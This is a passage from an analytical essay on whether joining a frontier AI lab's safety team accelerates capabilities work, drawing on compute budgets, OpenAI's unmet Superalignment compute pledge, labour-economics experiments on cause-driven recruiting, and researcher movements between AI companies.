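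### Whether money is what the company lacks

An extra dollar advances capabilities work only if a lack of money is holding that work back. Economists call the value of one more unit of a resource its shadow price. At a company with plenty of cash and too few chips, cash has a shadow price close to zero and compute has a high one.

Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis of the company's filing to offer shares to the public. A company in that position doesn't postpone a training run for lack of $200,000.

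Anthropic does seem to be short of chips. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the amended filing that the company spent $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on compute rented on short-term commitments, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. A company pays such a premium when it can't get enough compute any other way. The short-term compute and $2 billion of charges for matching donations turned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million. *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (钛媒体, 2026) reports that the company's whole bill for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter was $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% the quarter before. At that rate, $200,000 covers less than three minutes of compute and infrastructure.

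Such a company can still use cash to rent more chips at the higher price. But the number it rents depends on how many are available and how much it expects to earn from them. One person's wage discount changes neither, so the company most likely keeps the savings as cash.

Over a longer period, money could run short. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is almost seven times the cash it held in June. The first version of the filing implied roughly $800 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) mentions a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments outside that total. If revenue fell short of what these contracts require, money would again limit what the company could fund, and Lamont's findings on oil companies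 suggest which parts might lose funding.

OpenAI depends more on outside capital. It reportedly spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13.07 billion, or about $2.60 for every dollar it took in. Savings are worth more to a company that has to keep raising money, because they slightly postpone the next funding round. But here too, $200,000 covers only about three minutes of spending.

### What safety teams get

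Compute used for a safety experiment is unavailable for other work, even at a company with plenty of cash. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development during the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company added that this share doesn't measure its total safety effort, because safety research often needs much less compute than training a leading model, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reported. The estimate covers one week at one company, and the company chose what to count.

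Olson's 3.4% is a share of staff across four companies, so the two figures don't show that safety researchers get more compute than their colleagues. But compute may well cost more than the people who use it. Suppose half of Anthropic's quarterly bill pays for research and development, and 200 people share the safety portion (both numbers are invented). The safety portion then comes to about $1.2 billion a year, or $6 million a person, which is several times what most of them could earn. The next hire might get much less than the average, or might only share chips the team already has.

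Safety researchers will probably use more compute as AI does more of the research. Anthropic estimated that by August 2026 its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. A researcher who directs a group of AI agents needs compute for the agents' reasoning as well as for experiments. If this trend continues, a safety hire will affect capabilities teams more through compute use and less through salary.

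### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over the next four years. No AI company had publicly set aside so much compute, its scarcest resource, for safety before.

People familiar with the team's work told Fortune in May 2024 that it never got close to 20% and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Leike resigned that month and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

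The promise was also smaller than it sounded. It covered a share of the compute OpenAI had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, which was a fixed amount. If the company's total compute doubled every year, that amount would have fallen from 20% of the total to 10% after one year, 5% after two and 2.5% after three. Spreading it over four years might have meant using only a quarter of it each year. On one reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise while giving the team a low single-digit percentage of its chips. OpenAI never published the calculation, so outsiders could not tell which reading it intended.

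Secrecy of this kind let district officials in Uganda take money meant for local schools. Inman reports that only 15 cents of each dollar the central government sent used to reach the schools, because the officials took the rest. After the government publicised the amounts and gave village councils the power to monitor spending, 85 cents arrived. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies do something comparable by regularly reporting how much compute goes to capabilities research, safety research and customers, and letting outside auditors check. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have independent evaluators monitor figures like its own.

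An auditor would need a definition of safety work, and companies would have a reason to stretch it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than let real capabilities work go uncounted. Their definition might put Anthropic's share above or below 6%. Without an agreed definition, new promises could fail as earlier ones did. ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, asks companies to commit a quarter of their compute to safety once their models reach a set score on a capabilities index, citing nuclear plants, which often spend 20% to 30% of their capital costs on safety. That is more than OpenAI promised in 2023, and a company could miss it just as quietly unless somebody checked.

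### What capabilities teams will give up

Leo Gao, who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, thinks critics look at the wrong resource. He agrees that safety can't cut deeply into capabilities work, but says capabilities teams guard their time most closely. They hate when a safety review delays a release. They mind much less if a safety team takes 5% of the compute, and even less if that team stays out of their way. Yet 5% of a leading company's compute is an enormous amount for safety research. Gao concludes that each side can trade something it values little for something it values a lot, and that capabilities teams will grumble about the salaries and chips but won't fight over them.

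A simple model of research progress gives this some support. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If a company cuts the compute for capabilities research by 5% and keeps labour the same, progress slows by about 2.3%, because 0.95^0.45 is 0.977. A year's progress then takes about eight and a half days longer. A 20% cut adds about 39 days, which may help explain why OpenAI's leaders were reluctant to deliver the compute. The exponents are one modeller's assumption, and the equation ignores the compute used for a model's final training.

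The same equation shows that one person's effect is tiny. If a hire took $6 million of compute a year from the capabilities teams in the invented example, a year's progress would take about an hour and a quarter longer. If the company spent $133,000 from a wage discount on chips for those teams, it would save less than two minutes. The effect of losing the compute is about 45 times as large. A hire who shares the safety team's existing chips would not slow the capabilities teams in this way.

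One reader replied that Gao had described a public relations shield, because a company whose safety staff never delay a release gives up little and looks responsible while its main research continues. The reader said that OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team after the team claimed enough compute to slow the company down. The essay Gao was responding to argues more broadly that AI companies fund safety projects while they are cheap and drop them when they conflict with growth. Its writer could think of only one clear counterexample in four years, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

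Gao answered that a trade can benefit both sides without delaying anything, provided the safety team does good work with what it gets. If the work is useless, it hardly matters who pays for it. He added that breaking the Superalignment promise hurt even OpenAI's own interests, because the damage to its reputation outweighed what it had gained by making the promise.

Gao and the reader expect much the same behaviour from companies when safety teams ask for little. They disagree about whether a few per cent of the compute is enough for research that reduces the danger, and we can't settle that by looking at budgets. The record favours the sceptics on larger requests, since the one public promise of a large share failed. For someone considering a job, the post's effect through money therefore seems small in either direction. A team whose plans need a fifth of the company's chips also probably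 won't get them.

Safety compute doesn't have to come from capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving chips from customers to safety reduces the services customers get but doesn't delay new capabilities, whereas moving them from capabilities research does cause delays. In Gan's main example, an early shift of compute from customers to safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research improves on this by less than one percentage point. Those percentages depend heavily on how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody knows. A candidate who hopes to slow a company down by using its chips would first have to find out whether those chips would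 otherwise go to capabilities research or to customers.

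## Estimating what a good cause is worth in recruiting

A safety hire could affect recruiting more than budgets, because a company's reputation may reach every candidate it tries to hire. Suppose a capabilities researcher has an offer of w from this company and w* from a rival, and sees no other difference between the jobs. If working for a company that takes safety seriously is worth v dollars a year to the researcher, the researcher joins whenever

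w + v > w*

The researcher gets the equivalent of a pay rise that the company doesn't pay for. The company can offer less and still hire the researcher, and the saving then acts like the wage discount described earlier. Or it can keep pay the same and hire more researchers, some of whom may also stay longer. It can't do both in full, so an estimate that adds the whole wage saving to the whole gain in recruits counts v twice.

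Burbano's *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016) gives two reasons why v might be positive even for people who won't do the good work themselves. They may find a job more meaningful at an employer that does some good. Or they may take good conduct toward outsiders as a sign that the employer treats its staff fairly, which even an entirely selfish worker would want. Burbano's survey data fit the second reason better but show only a correlation. An AI researcher with friends inside a company already knows how it treats its staff, so the second reason may add little to v in AI.

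### Pay that workers give up

Comparing average pay at different employers doesn't reveal v, because the most capable people tend to get offers that are better in every way. Scott Stern's 2004 study, which Burbano cites, avoided this problem by comparing job offers made to the same postdoctoral biologist. Offers with more freedom to do science tended to pay less, but this discount appeared only when comparing offers to the same person. Stern's biologists resemble AI researchers more closely than the workers in the later experiments do, but they accepted lower pay for their own scientific freedom, and an employer's good conduct may be worth less to them.

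Burbano tested directly whether a firm's good conduct lowers the pay workers ask for. Posing as a firm on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small tasks for cents, Burbano asked 434 American workers for the lowest payment they would accept for a one-minute job. Burbano then drew a payment at random and gave the work only to people who had said they would accept it, so they had a reason to answer honestly. Workers who had read about the firm's charitable giving asked for 14.0 cents on average, about 11% less than the 15.8 cents the others asked for. The difference was only marginally significant.

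The message had a larger effect on the best workers. Without it, workers with perfect approval ratings asked for about 7 cents more than the rest, and the message removed about 6 cents of that difference. If good causes appeal most to the most capable people, AI companies have a lot to gain from using them to recruit. But the estimate is uncertain, because only about two dozen of the workers who saw no message had perfect ratings.

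In Burbano's second experiment, 79 freelancers bid for data-entry jobs at a real start-up. Those who read that the company wanted to help the community and the environment bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 the others bid. A few very high bids account for much of this difference. The gap fell to $28 after Burbano dropped the bids furthest from the average and adjusted for gender and experience. The message also promised customers excellent service, and some freelancers may have responded to that.

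*Polarizing Corporations* (Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues, 2023) used a setting closer to an ordinary job search. Job seekers on one of Latin America's largest job-matching platforms rated invented postings, some of which mentioned good environmental, social and governance (ESG) practices. In a summary titled *Is ESG Making the Job Market More Polarized?*, Rauter (2025), one of the researchers, puts the value of an ESG signal at 10% of average wages. The signal attracted about 60% as much interest as permission to work from home.

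Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues (2025) report in *ESG Is the Most Polarizing Nonwage Amenity* that Brazilian job seekers disagreed about ESG more than about any of the 17 other benefits in the experiment. Highly educated, white and politically liberal job seekers valued it most. Those with degrees cared especially about governance, which is probably the part of ESG closest to an AI company's safety rules. Judging by education alone, AI researchers should value a good cause more than the average job seeker in the experiment did.

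### Who applies and how well they work

In *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) set up their own data-entry company to find out whether a good cause attracts better workers as well as more of them. In 2016 they placed the same advertisement on Craigslist in 12 American cities. The 1,103 people who asked for details received an email offering either $11 or $15 an hour. About half the emails also had four extra sentences saying that the company wanted to help charities in areas such as education and charged them only its costs. The table gives the share of people who then applied.

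| Email | $11 an hour | $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| No cause mentioned | 30.1% | 40.8% |
| Cause mentioned | 38.2% | 49.4% |

The four sentences raised applications by about 24%, and the extra $4 an hour raised them by about 32%. If applications rise evenly with pay between the two wages, the cause was worth about $3 an hour, or 28% of the lower wage. The paper's abstract compares the cause to a 36% pay rise, but that is the full $4, which raised applications more than the cause did.

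Hedblom and colleagues then hired 170 of the applicants at random to describe street photographs and tracked their work. By their estimate, people whose recruiting email mentioned the cause took about 15% less time per photograph and were about 4% more accurate. They also worked fewer hours a day, although Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* had reported longer hours from an earlier version of the study. All the workers, whichever email they had received, saw reminders of the cause on alternate days, and the reminders cut the time per photograph by a further 24%. A safety reputation might therefore also get more work out of the capabilities researchers a company already has.

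A good reputation helps a company with every hire, so the same spending on it is worth more to a larger company. Hedblom and colleagues calculated that a firm with more than 411 data-entry workers would profit from spending $1 million a year on social responsibility, through better recruits alone. At 411 workers, that is about $2,400 each. An AI company with thousands of staff could have a similar reason to pay for a visible safety team even if the team's research achieved nothing, which is the worry about safetywashing.

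Good causes can also make workers behave worse. John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than 3,000 people on Mechanical Turk to transcribe images and paid part of the wage in advance, which made cheating easy. Chicago Booth reports that workers who read about the employer's donations to UNICEF were 20% more likely to take the money without finishing or to report readable images as unreadable. When the employer said it was donating on the workers' behalf, the number of cheaters rose by 30%. List and Momeni attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done some good allow themselves to do something bad.

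*Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2018) found the opposite. Burbano and Chiles hired people to make five phone calls each, to numbers the researchers secretly owned. Workers who read about the employer's social responsibility lied about 0.65 fewer of their five calls on average. Burbano and Chiles point out that List and Momeni's main result was statistically significant only when the message mentioned donating on the workers' behalf. An AI company might come close to that wording if it told capabilities researchers that joining made them part of the safety effort. Some of them might then feel less need to be careful in their own work.

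A company's support for a cause also has to look sincere. Chicago Booth describes research by Lea Cassar and Stephan Meier, who found that a company impressed employees less if it had donated to charity only after market research suggested that donating would help the business. So a safety team probably won't attract many candidates if they see it as a recruiting tool.

### What AI researchers say they want

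No survey or choice experiment appears to have measured how much pay, compute or colleague quality AI researchers would give up for an employer with a better safety record. The closest surveys cover social impact or ethics in general.

*Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) surveyed 254 people who had recently earned AI doctorates in the United States. Between 64% and 70% said that growth opportunities, colleagues and culture, freedom to pursue their research interests, and interesting technical problems were each extremely important in a job. About half said the same of social impact, and similar shares said it of salary and location. Social impact mattered less when people explained why they had taken the job they did. Only 42% of American citizens put it among their five main reasons, and a smaller share of foreigners did.

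Only 11% of the people invited to take that survey completed it, all by January 2020. Access to compute ranked near the bottom, but it may matter more now that AI companies are short of chips. The high score for colleagues suggests that a reputation for safety may also help recruiting indirectly, in a way that a question about safety wouldn't measure. If that reputation attracts a few outstanding researchers, others may follow to work with them, including people who don't care about safety.

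*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 survey of machine-learning researchers, found that a strong majority wanted safety research to have priority. But people can support safety research without accepting a lower salary to work on it. For *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues asked 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Most ranked pay, location and workplace culture above ethical and social issues. Many who had ethical concerns about companies applied to them anyway. Some wanted the money, including one who would "take an internship from Satan if it means I don't go homeless", and others said unethical employers were impossible to avoid.

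The ethical concerns in that survey included military work and privacy, but not the dangers of advanced AI. A researcher with several high offers is also financially secure and can be choosier than a student. Still, people already working in AI also rank pay and interesting work highly in surveys. In a survey by G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, 68% of AI professionals called competitive pay and benefits very important. ITMO News reports that in a study by the Russian technology company VK and ITMO University, 70% of machine-learning specialists called interesting tasks crucial in choosing an employer, and 48% called a high salary crucial.

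An experiment like the Brazilian one could measure v for AI researchers by showing them pairs of job offers that differ in pay, compute, colleagues and safety record. Until someone runs it, any figure for v has to come from other kinds of workers.

### Turning an effect size into recruits

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year apply for capabilities jobs at a company, which makes 50 offers and hires the 30 people who accept. Now suppose a safety reputation raises applications by 24%, the increase Hedblom and colleagues found from a good cause, and the new applicants are as able as the old ones. If the company makes an offer to everyone above a quality bar, its hires also rise by 24%, from 30 to about 37.

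If the company has only 30 posts, it gains nobody, but it can be choosier. To keep the arithmetic simple, say that it can now hire the best 30 of 1,240 applicants instead of the best 30 of 1,000. If ability follows a bell curve and the company judges it perfectly, the average hire is about 0.08 standard deviations better. Suppose that one standard deviation of ability is worth 40% of an average researcher's output. The gain is then

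30 × 0.08 × 0.4 ≈ 1

or about as much as one extra researcher would produce. The same rise in applications is worth seven times as much to a company that hires everyone above its bar. That case probably fits the most sought-after researchers, since demand for them has far outpaced supply, as Fortune (2025) reported.

A good cause may also attract more capable applicants. The data-entry workers recruited with the cause were about 0.26 standard deviations faster. If every applicant to the AI company were better by that much, the extra output from its 30 hires would be about what three more researchers would produce, in addition to the gain from a larger pool. But the company hires only from the top of its pool, so it would gain nothing if the average rose only because fewer weak candidates applied.

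Well-known AI companies may already hear from most of the people they would want to hire. If so, reputation could matter most at the offer stage, when a candidate chooses between two companies. In the example, 20 people turn the company down. If a tenth of them accepted instead because of its reputation, the company would gain two researchers.

### From data entry to AI research

Hedblom's workers earned $11 or $15 an hour and worked from home for at most ten days. At $15 an hour, a full-time worker would earn about $30,000 a year, so a researcher on $1 million earns about 33 times as much. Nobody has tested whether v grows with pay over that range. If v stays at $3 an hour, it is about $6,100 a year, or 0.6% of the researcher's pay. If v is a fixed share of pay, the 10% figure from Brazil would make it $100,000 a year.

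For the data-entry workers, each 1% of extra pay raised applications by about 0.88%. The next table applies that ratio to the company with 1,000 applicants and compares the results with the full 24%.

| What the reputation is worth | Extra applicants | Extra hires with a quality bar | Extra output with 30 fixed posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% more applications | 240 | 7.2 | 1.0 researcher |
| 10% of pay | 88 | 2.6 | 0.4 researchers |
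| $6,100 a year | 5 | 0.2 | under 0.1 researchers |

The middle row is probably the best starting point. An extra dollar matters less to richer people, so they should be willing to give up more dollars for a cause they care about. But the ratio of 0.88 also comes from data-entry workers, and it could be quite different for people choosing a career. All three rows compare a company that has a good reputation with one that has none, and a single safety hire accounts for only part of that difference.

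The workers in these experiments also knew almost nothing else about the employer, so four sentences in an email could easily change their opinion of it. AI researchers can read years of news about a company and talk to people who have left it, so one more piece of good publicity should affect them less. But somebody who thinks AI might kill everyone could care far more about an employer's safety record than a data-entry worker cares about discounts for charities.

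How many recruits a company wins can also depend on how much people differ, which an average doesn't show. Suppose 100 candidates each value a safety reputation at 10% of their pay. If a rival offers 5% more, they all choose the company with the reputation, but if the rival offers 50% more, none of them do. Now suppose that ten of the candidates value the reputation as much as their whole salary and the other 90 don't care about it. The average is still 10%, but the company wins the same ten people whether the rival offers 5% or 50% more. The Brazilian results suggest that opinions about good causes are divided roughly like this, so a company with a good safety reputation may keep attracting a small group of researchers even when rivals pay much more.

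How much those ten people add to capabilities work overall depends on what they would have done otherwise. In Colonnelli and colleagues' model of the Brazilian labour market, ESG practices raise the total value that workers produce by at most 0.7%, and the gain comes from skilled workers moving to more productive firms. If the ten would have joined another AI company, the reputation mostly moves capabilities work from one company to another. If they would have refused to work on advanced AI anywhere else, all their capabilities work is an effect of the reputation.

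## Reading the hiring record of AI companies

Thousands of AI researchers have changed jobs, and most record the change on LinkedIn. Those records show which companies they chose but not why, so evidence about motives has to come from interviews, public statements and the timing of the moves.

### Who stays and who leaves

The best-known figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles. At Anthropic, 80% of recruits were still there two years after joining, against 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and for DeepMind the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

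Anthropic's two-point lead over DeepMind in staff retention means little. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, Anthropic's 80% rate covers people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, when the company was small. If there were 200 of them (an invented number), four more departures would have erased the lead. People also enter their own dates on LinkedIn, and some get them wrong or leave them out.

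The moves between companies are more striking, but part of the 8-to-1 ratio may reflect the companies' sizes. If OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic, and the same share of each company's engineers left for the other, three people would move to Anthropic for each one who moved to OpenAI, even if nobody preferred either. OpenAI also lost 33% of its recruits within two years while Anthropic lost 20%, which would raise the expected ratio to about 5 to 1. SignalFire's notes on method don't mention adjusting for size. If it didn't adjust, a preference for Anthropic has to explain only the gap between 5 and 8, along with OpenAI's higher rate of leaving. SignalFire didn't mention safety among its own explanations, which were that Anthropic was the hot new start-up, gave researchers autonomy and flexible work, and made a product that engineers liked using.

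SignalFire also compared how many engineers each company hired for every one it lost. OODA Loop gives the 2025 ratios as 2.68 for Anthropic, 2.18 for OpenAI, 2.07 for Meta and 1.17 for Google, so Anthropic's lead is much narrower on this measure. The firm's next annual report, SignalFire (2026), has no new figures on retention or on moves between AI companies, but it finds that human resources and recruiting staff make up 9.2% of the workforce at six leading AI developers. That is nearly three times the share Olson counted for safety staff at a slightly different group of companies.

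Newer figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 of these people for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Anthropic's research and engineering staff had been growing by about 152% a year and OpenAI's by 97%.

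Fast growth inflates such a ratio, but we can estimate by how much. If a company grows by g in a year and loses a share d of the staff it started with, it must hire g + d, so its hires per departure are

(g + d)/d = 1 + g/d

By Zeki's numbers, d is about 7% at Anthropic and 21% at OpenAI. If Anthropic had grown as fast as it did but lost people at OpenAI's rate, its ratio would have been 8.4 instead of 22, so growth explains only a small part of the gap. The calculation is rough because it combines growth rates averaged since 2022 with ratios for 2025. New recruits also often wait for their first shares to vest before leaving, so departure rates overstate employees' loyalty at companies with many recent hires.

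### Safety hires and capabilities hires

Jan Leike's move is the clearest case of a researcher changing companies over safety. He left OpenAI in May 2024 because he had lost confidence in its priorities, and within two weeks he joined Anthropic to lead similar research. But Leike is a safety researcher, so his move doesn't show that a safety reputation attracts people who do capabilities work. It also moved safety expertise from one leading company to another, which benefited the world only if Leike could do more at Anthropic.

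Anthropic's best-publicised recruits of 2026 were mostly people who would make its models more capable or help sell them. CRN's *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (2026) lists five. The table adds Max Schwarzer (exchange4media, *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic*, 2026) and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for using AI to predict protein structures.

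| Recruit | Came from | Work at Anthropic | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Schwarzer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning research | People he trusts there, and the company's talent, taste and values |
| Andrej Karpathy | His own education start-up; earlier OpenAI and Tesla | A new team for pre-training, the first stage of building a model | The next few years at the frontier will be formative |
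| Ross Nordeen | xAI | Computing capacity | To focus on compute, and a similar vision |
| Eric Boyd | Microsoft | Head of infrastructure | Leading models and a culture committed to the mission |
| Tim Hughes | Stack Infrastructure | Energy, land and leases for data centres | None reported |
| Joe Mellet | Google Cloud | Helping start-ups use its models | To return to early-stage building |
| John Jumper | Google DeepMind | Possibly biology | None |

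None of the seven people on CRN's list took a safety job. Anthropic may still have hired many safety researchers in 2026, because CRN writes for businesses that resell technology and would have had little reason to list them. Schwarzer and Boyd come closest to the pattern that worries critics. Both went into capabilities work and praised the company's values or mission, though each also praised something else and neither named a safety practice.

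We can only guess at Jumper's reasons. Fortune (2026) suggested money, and noted that Anthropic planned to do more in biology. Two colleagues from the same protein project, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed him soon after.

People can also move from safety to capabilities work after they are hired, so counting safety hires when they join will miss these changes. Lilian Weng led safety work at OpenAI before leaving in 2024 and co-founding the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. In the summer of 2026 she reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

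### What recruits say they came for

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the most prominent person to say that responsible conduct attracts recruits. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he wrote that the company had recruited thousands of candidates and that "many joined because we were known for some responsible or positive practice X". He did not say how many. Some of these practices might also be unrelated to safety, such as giving researchers more freedom.

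Amodei heard these reasons from people who had just accepted a job with him, after an interview process that rewards such answers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that every candidate goes through a culture interview. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. Another wrote anonymously that they admitted they wouldn't be happy, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching, so many probably know what to say. The interview may still pick out people who mean it. Either way, Anthropic's staff will cite the mission more often than its applicants as a whole would.

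Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (3 August 2026) cites a single unnamed source who said Amodei had expressed concern that new people were coming to Anthropic for the money instead of the mission. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries* reports that people online responded by pointing out that the company paid the most.

The essay and the reported worry can both be accurate, because the essay covers everyone since 2021 and the worry concerns recent arrivals. Anthropic had 2,500 employees in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and 5,300 by the time it sold shares to the public in November, so more than half of the staff had joined since February. A safety hire today affects the choices of people like these recent arrivals, so testimony about early recruits may exaggerate how much safety hiring helps recruitment.

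### Pay, shares, products and colleagues

Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, puts the average employee's stake at more than $40 million at the initial share price. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and $1.35 trillion after the November sale. Allowing for new shares, a $1 million stake in February might have been worth about $3 million by then. Anyone who foresaw even part of that rise had a much stronger reason to join than the $100,000 a year that a safety reputation might be worth, based on the Brazilian figures.

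Expected share gains explain moves out of Google and Meta, whose shares already traded publicly, better than moves out of OpenAI, whose staff were also waiting for a public sale. They also don't fit the timing very well. SignalFire's figures show that people were already leaving OpenAI for Anthropic much more often than the reverse in 2023 and 2024. That was before most of the rise in Anthropic's value and before its coding product became an "obsession" among engineers, as Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026) described it.

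Meta's recruiting campaign of summer 2025, when it offered some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars, is a test of how much pay matters. *Anthropic's Standoff With Pentagon Has Provided Talent War Advantage*, a Wall Street Journal report by Meghan Bobrowsky reposted by Low (2026), describes how OpenAI answered with bonuses. Amodei said he refused to change anyone's pay at Anthropic, told staff they were there for the mission, and lost two people to Meta while OpenAI lost "several dozen". If "several dozen" means 36 and OpenAI had three times as many potential targets, OpenAI still lost people at six times Anthropic's rate.

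This is the best evidence that some capabilities researchers will give up pay to stay at Anthropic. But Amodei supplied the figures, and nobody has published how many offers Meta made at each company. If Meta made ten times as many offers at OpenAI, the difference mostly disappears. Staff who expected Anthropic's value to rise sharply could also have turned Meta down for financial reasons.

Axios reports that Anthropic doesn't negotiate offers. A safety hire there can't easily accept less than the next candidate at the same level, so the individual wage discount from the earlier budget example is probably close to zero. With pay fixed, a better reputation helps the company mainly by getting more people, including capabilities researchers, to accept its offers. There may be little room for improvement, since SignalFire has put Anthropic's offer acceptance rate at 95%. At that rate, the company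 in the earlier hiring example would lose two or three of its 50 candidates instead of 20, and a better reputation could win over at most those two or three. Reputation could still affect who applies.

Colleagues are harder to separate from safety as a reason for joining a company. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) notes that one or two important hires can lead to others, as Jumper's move seems to have done. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it was neglecting safety, and Amodei says that almost all of the first 20 employees are still at Anthropic. Someone who joins in 2026 to work with them may not care about safety, but wouldn't be there if the founders hadn't cared about it. That could also be true of someone who joins because of Anthropic's successful products, if those early employees built them. So Anthropic's safety reputation could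 explain much of its past success in hiring, even if one more safety researcher would now do almost nothing to help it recruit.

People left DeepMind for several reasons, none of which concerned safety. By Zeki's count, 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Current and former staff told Nolan about cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. DeepMind had also tightened its publishing rules, including a six-month embargo on some papers, which would have bothered people who, like Stern's biologists, value scientific freedom.

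### Before and after the Pentagon dispute

A sudden change in a company's reputation could help distinguish between these explanations. In late February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) suggested that Anthropic's refusal could help it recruit idealistic engineers.

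Bobrowsky's report called the result a "momentary advantage" in hiring, but there are few known cases. At least two senior people left OpenAI. Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw robotics hardware, said she left because of the Pentagon contract. Schwarzer went to Anthropic and said he looked forward to supporting his friends there "at this important time". Far more people expressed support for Anthropic than changed jobs. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 30 employees of OpenAI and DeepMind backed Anthropic in court, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Dean did leave Google that August, but for a new start-up.

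A proper test would compare the change in moves to Anthropic with the change in moves elsewhere. For example, moves from OpenAI to Anthropic might rise from 10 a month before the dispute to 18 after it, while moves from OpenAI to other AI companies rise from 20 to 24. If moves to Anthropic had also grown by 20%, there would have been 12 a month, so the estimated effect of the dispute is the other six a month.

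But Anthropic's business was also growing in the same months. Daily sign-ups for Claude had already tripled since November, according to Semafor's *Downloads of Anthropic’s Claude surge after Pentagon spat* (2026), and the company's revenue later passed $30 billion. Some of the extra six might have joined because of the products or the shares.

One way around this is to compare people within the same company. More than 330 employees of OpenAI and DeepMind signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, some by name. A better product should attract signers and non-signers about equally. If moves to Anthropic tripled among signers and rose by half among non-signers, the dispute would be a likely reason for the difference. Signers may have been friendlier to Anthropic all along, so the test has to compare changes in each group's rate of moves, not the rates themselves.

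Bad news would make an even better test, because the appeal of the company's shares and products would not explain a fall in hiring. Anthropic changed a long-standing safety policy in early 2026, which contributed to the resignation of Mrinank Sharma, one of its safety researchers. But the Pentagon dispute followed within weeks and probably improved the company's reputation, which makes the effect of the policy change hard to isolate. Nobody has published either comparison. Even a clear result would measure the effect of a decision by Anthropic's leaders about military contracts, which is very different from the effect of hiring one researcher.

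### Whether recruits make rivals safer

Amodei argues that recruits can improve the companies they turn down. When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the other companies why. He writes that after a few have done so, the other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail", and he calls this part of a "race to the top". In a 2024 version that Fore quotes, the rival gets sick of hearing the same reason and soon has "a team that's doing the same thing". If Amodei is right, a recruiting advantage has a benefit that the earlier calculations left out.

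Neither version names a practice, a rival or a recruit. There are documented cases of companies adopting something like Anthropic's policies, but other pressures explain them at least as well:

- *Scaling policies.* In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy tying its safeguards to how dangerous its models had become. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December and DeepMind did so in May 2024. Governments were asking for such policies at the same time, and the British government had requested them before its AI summit in November 2023.
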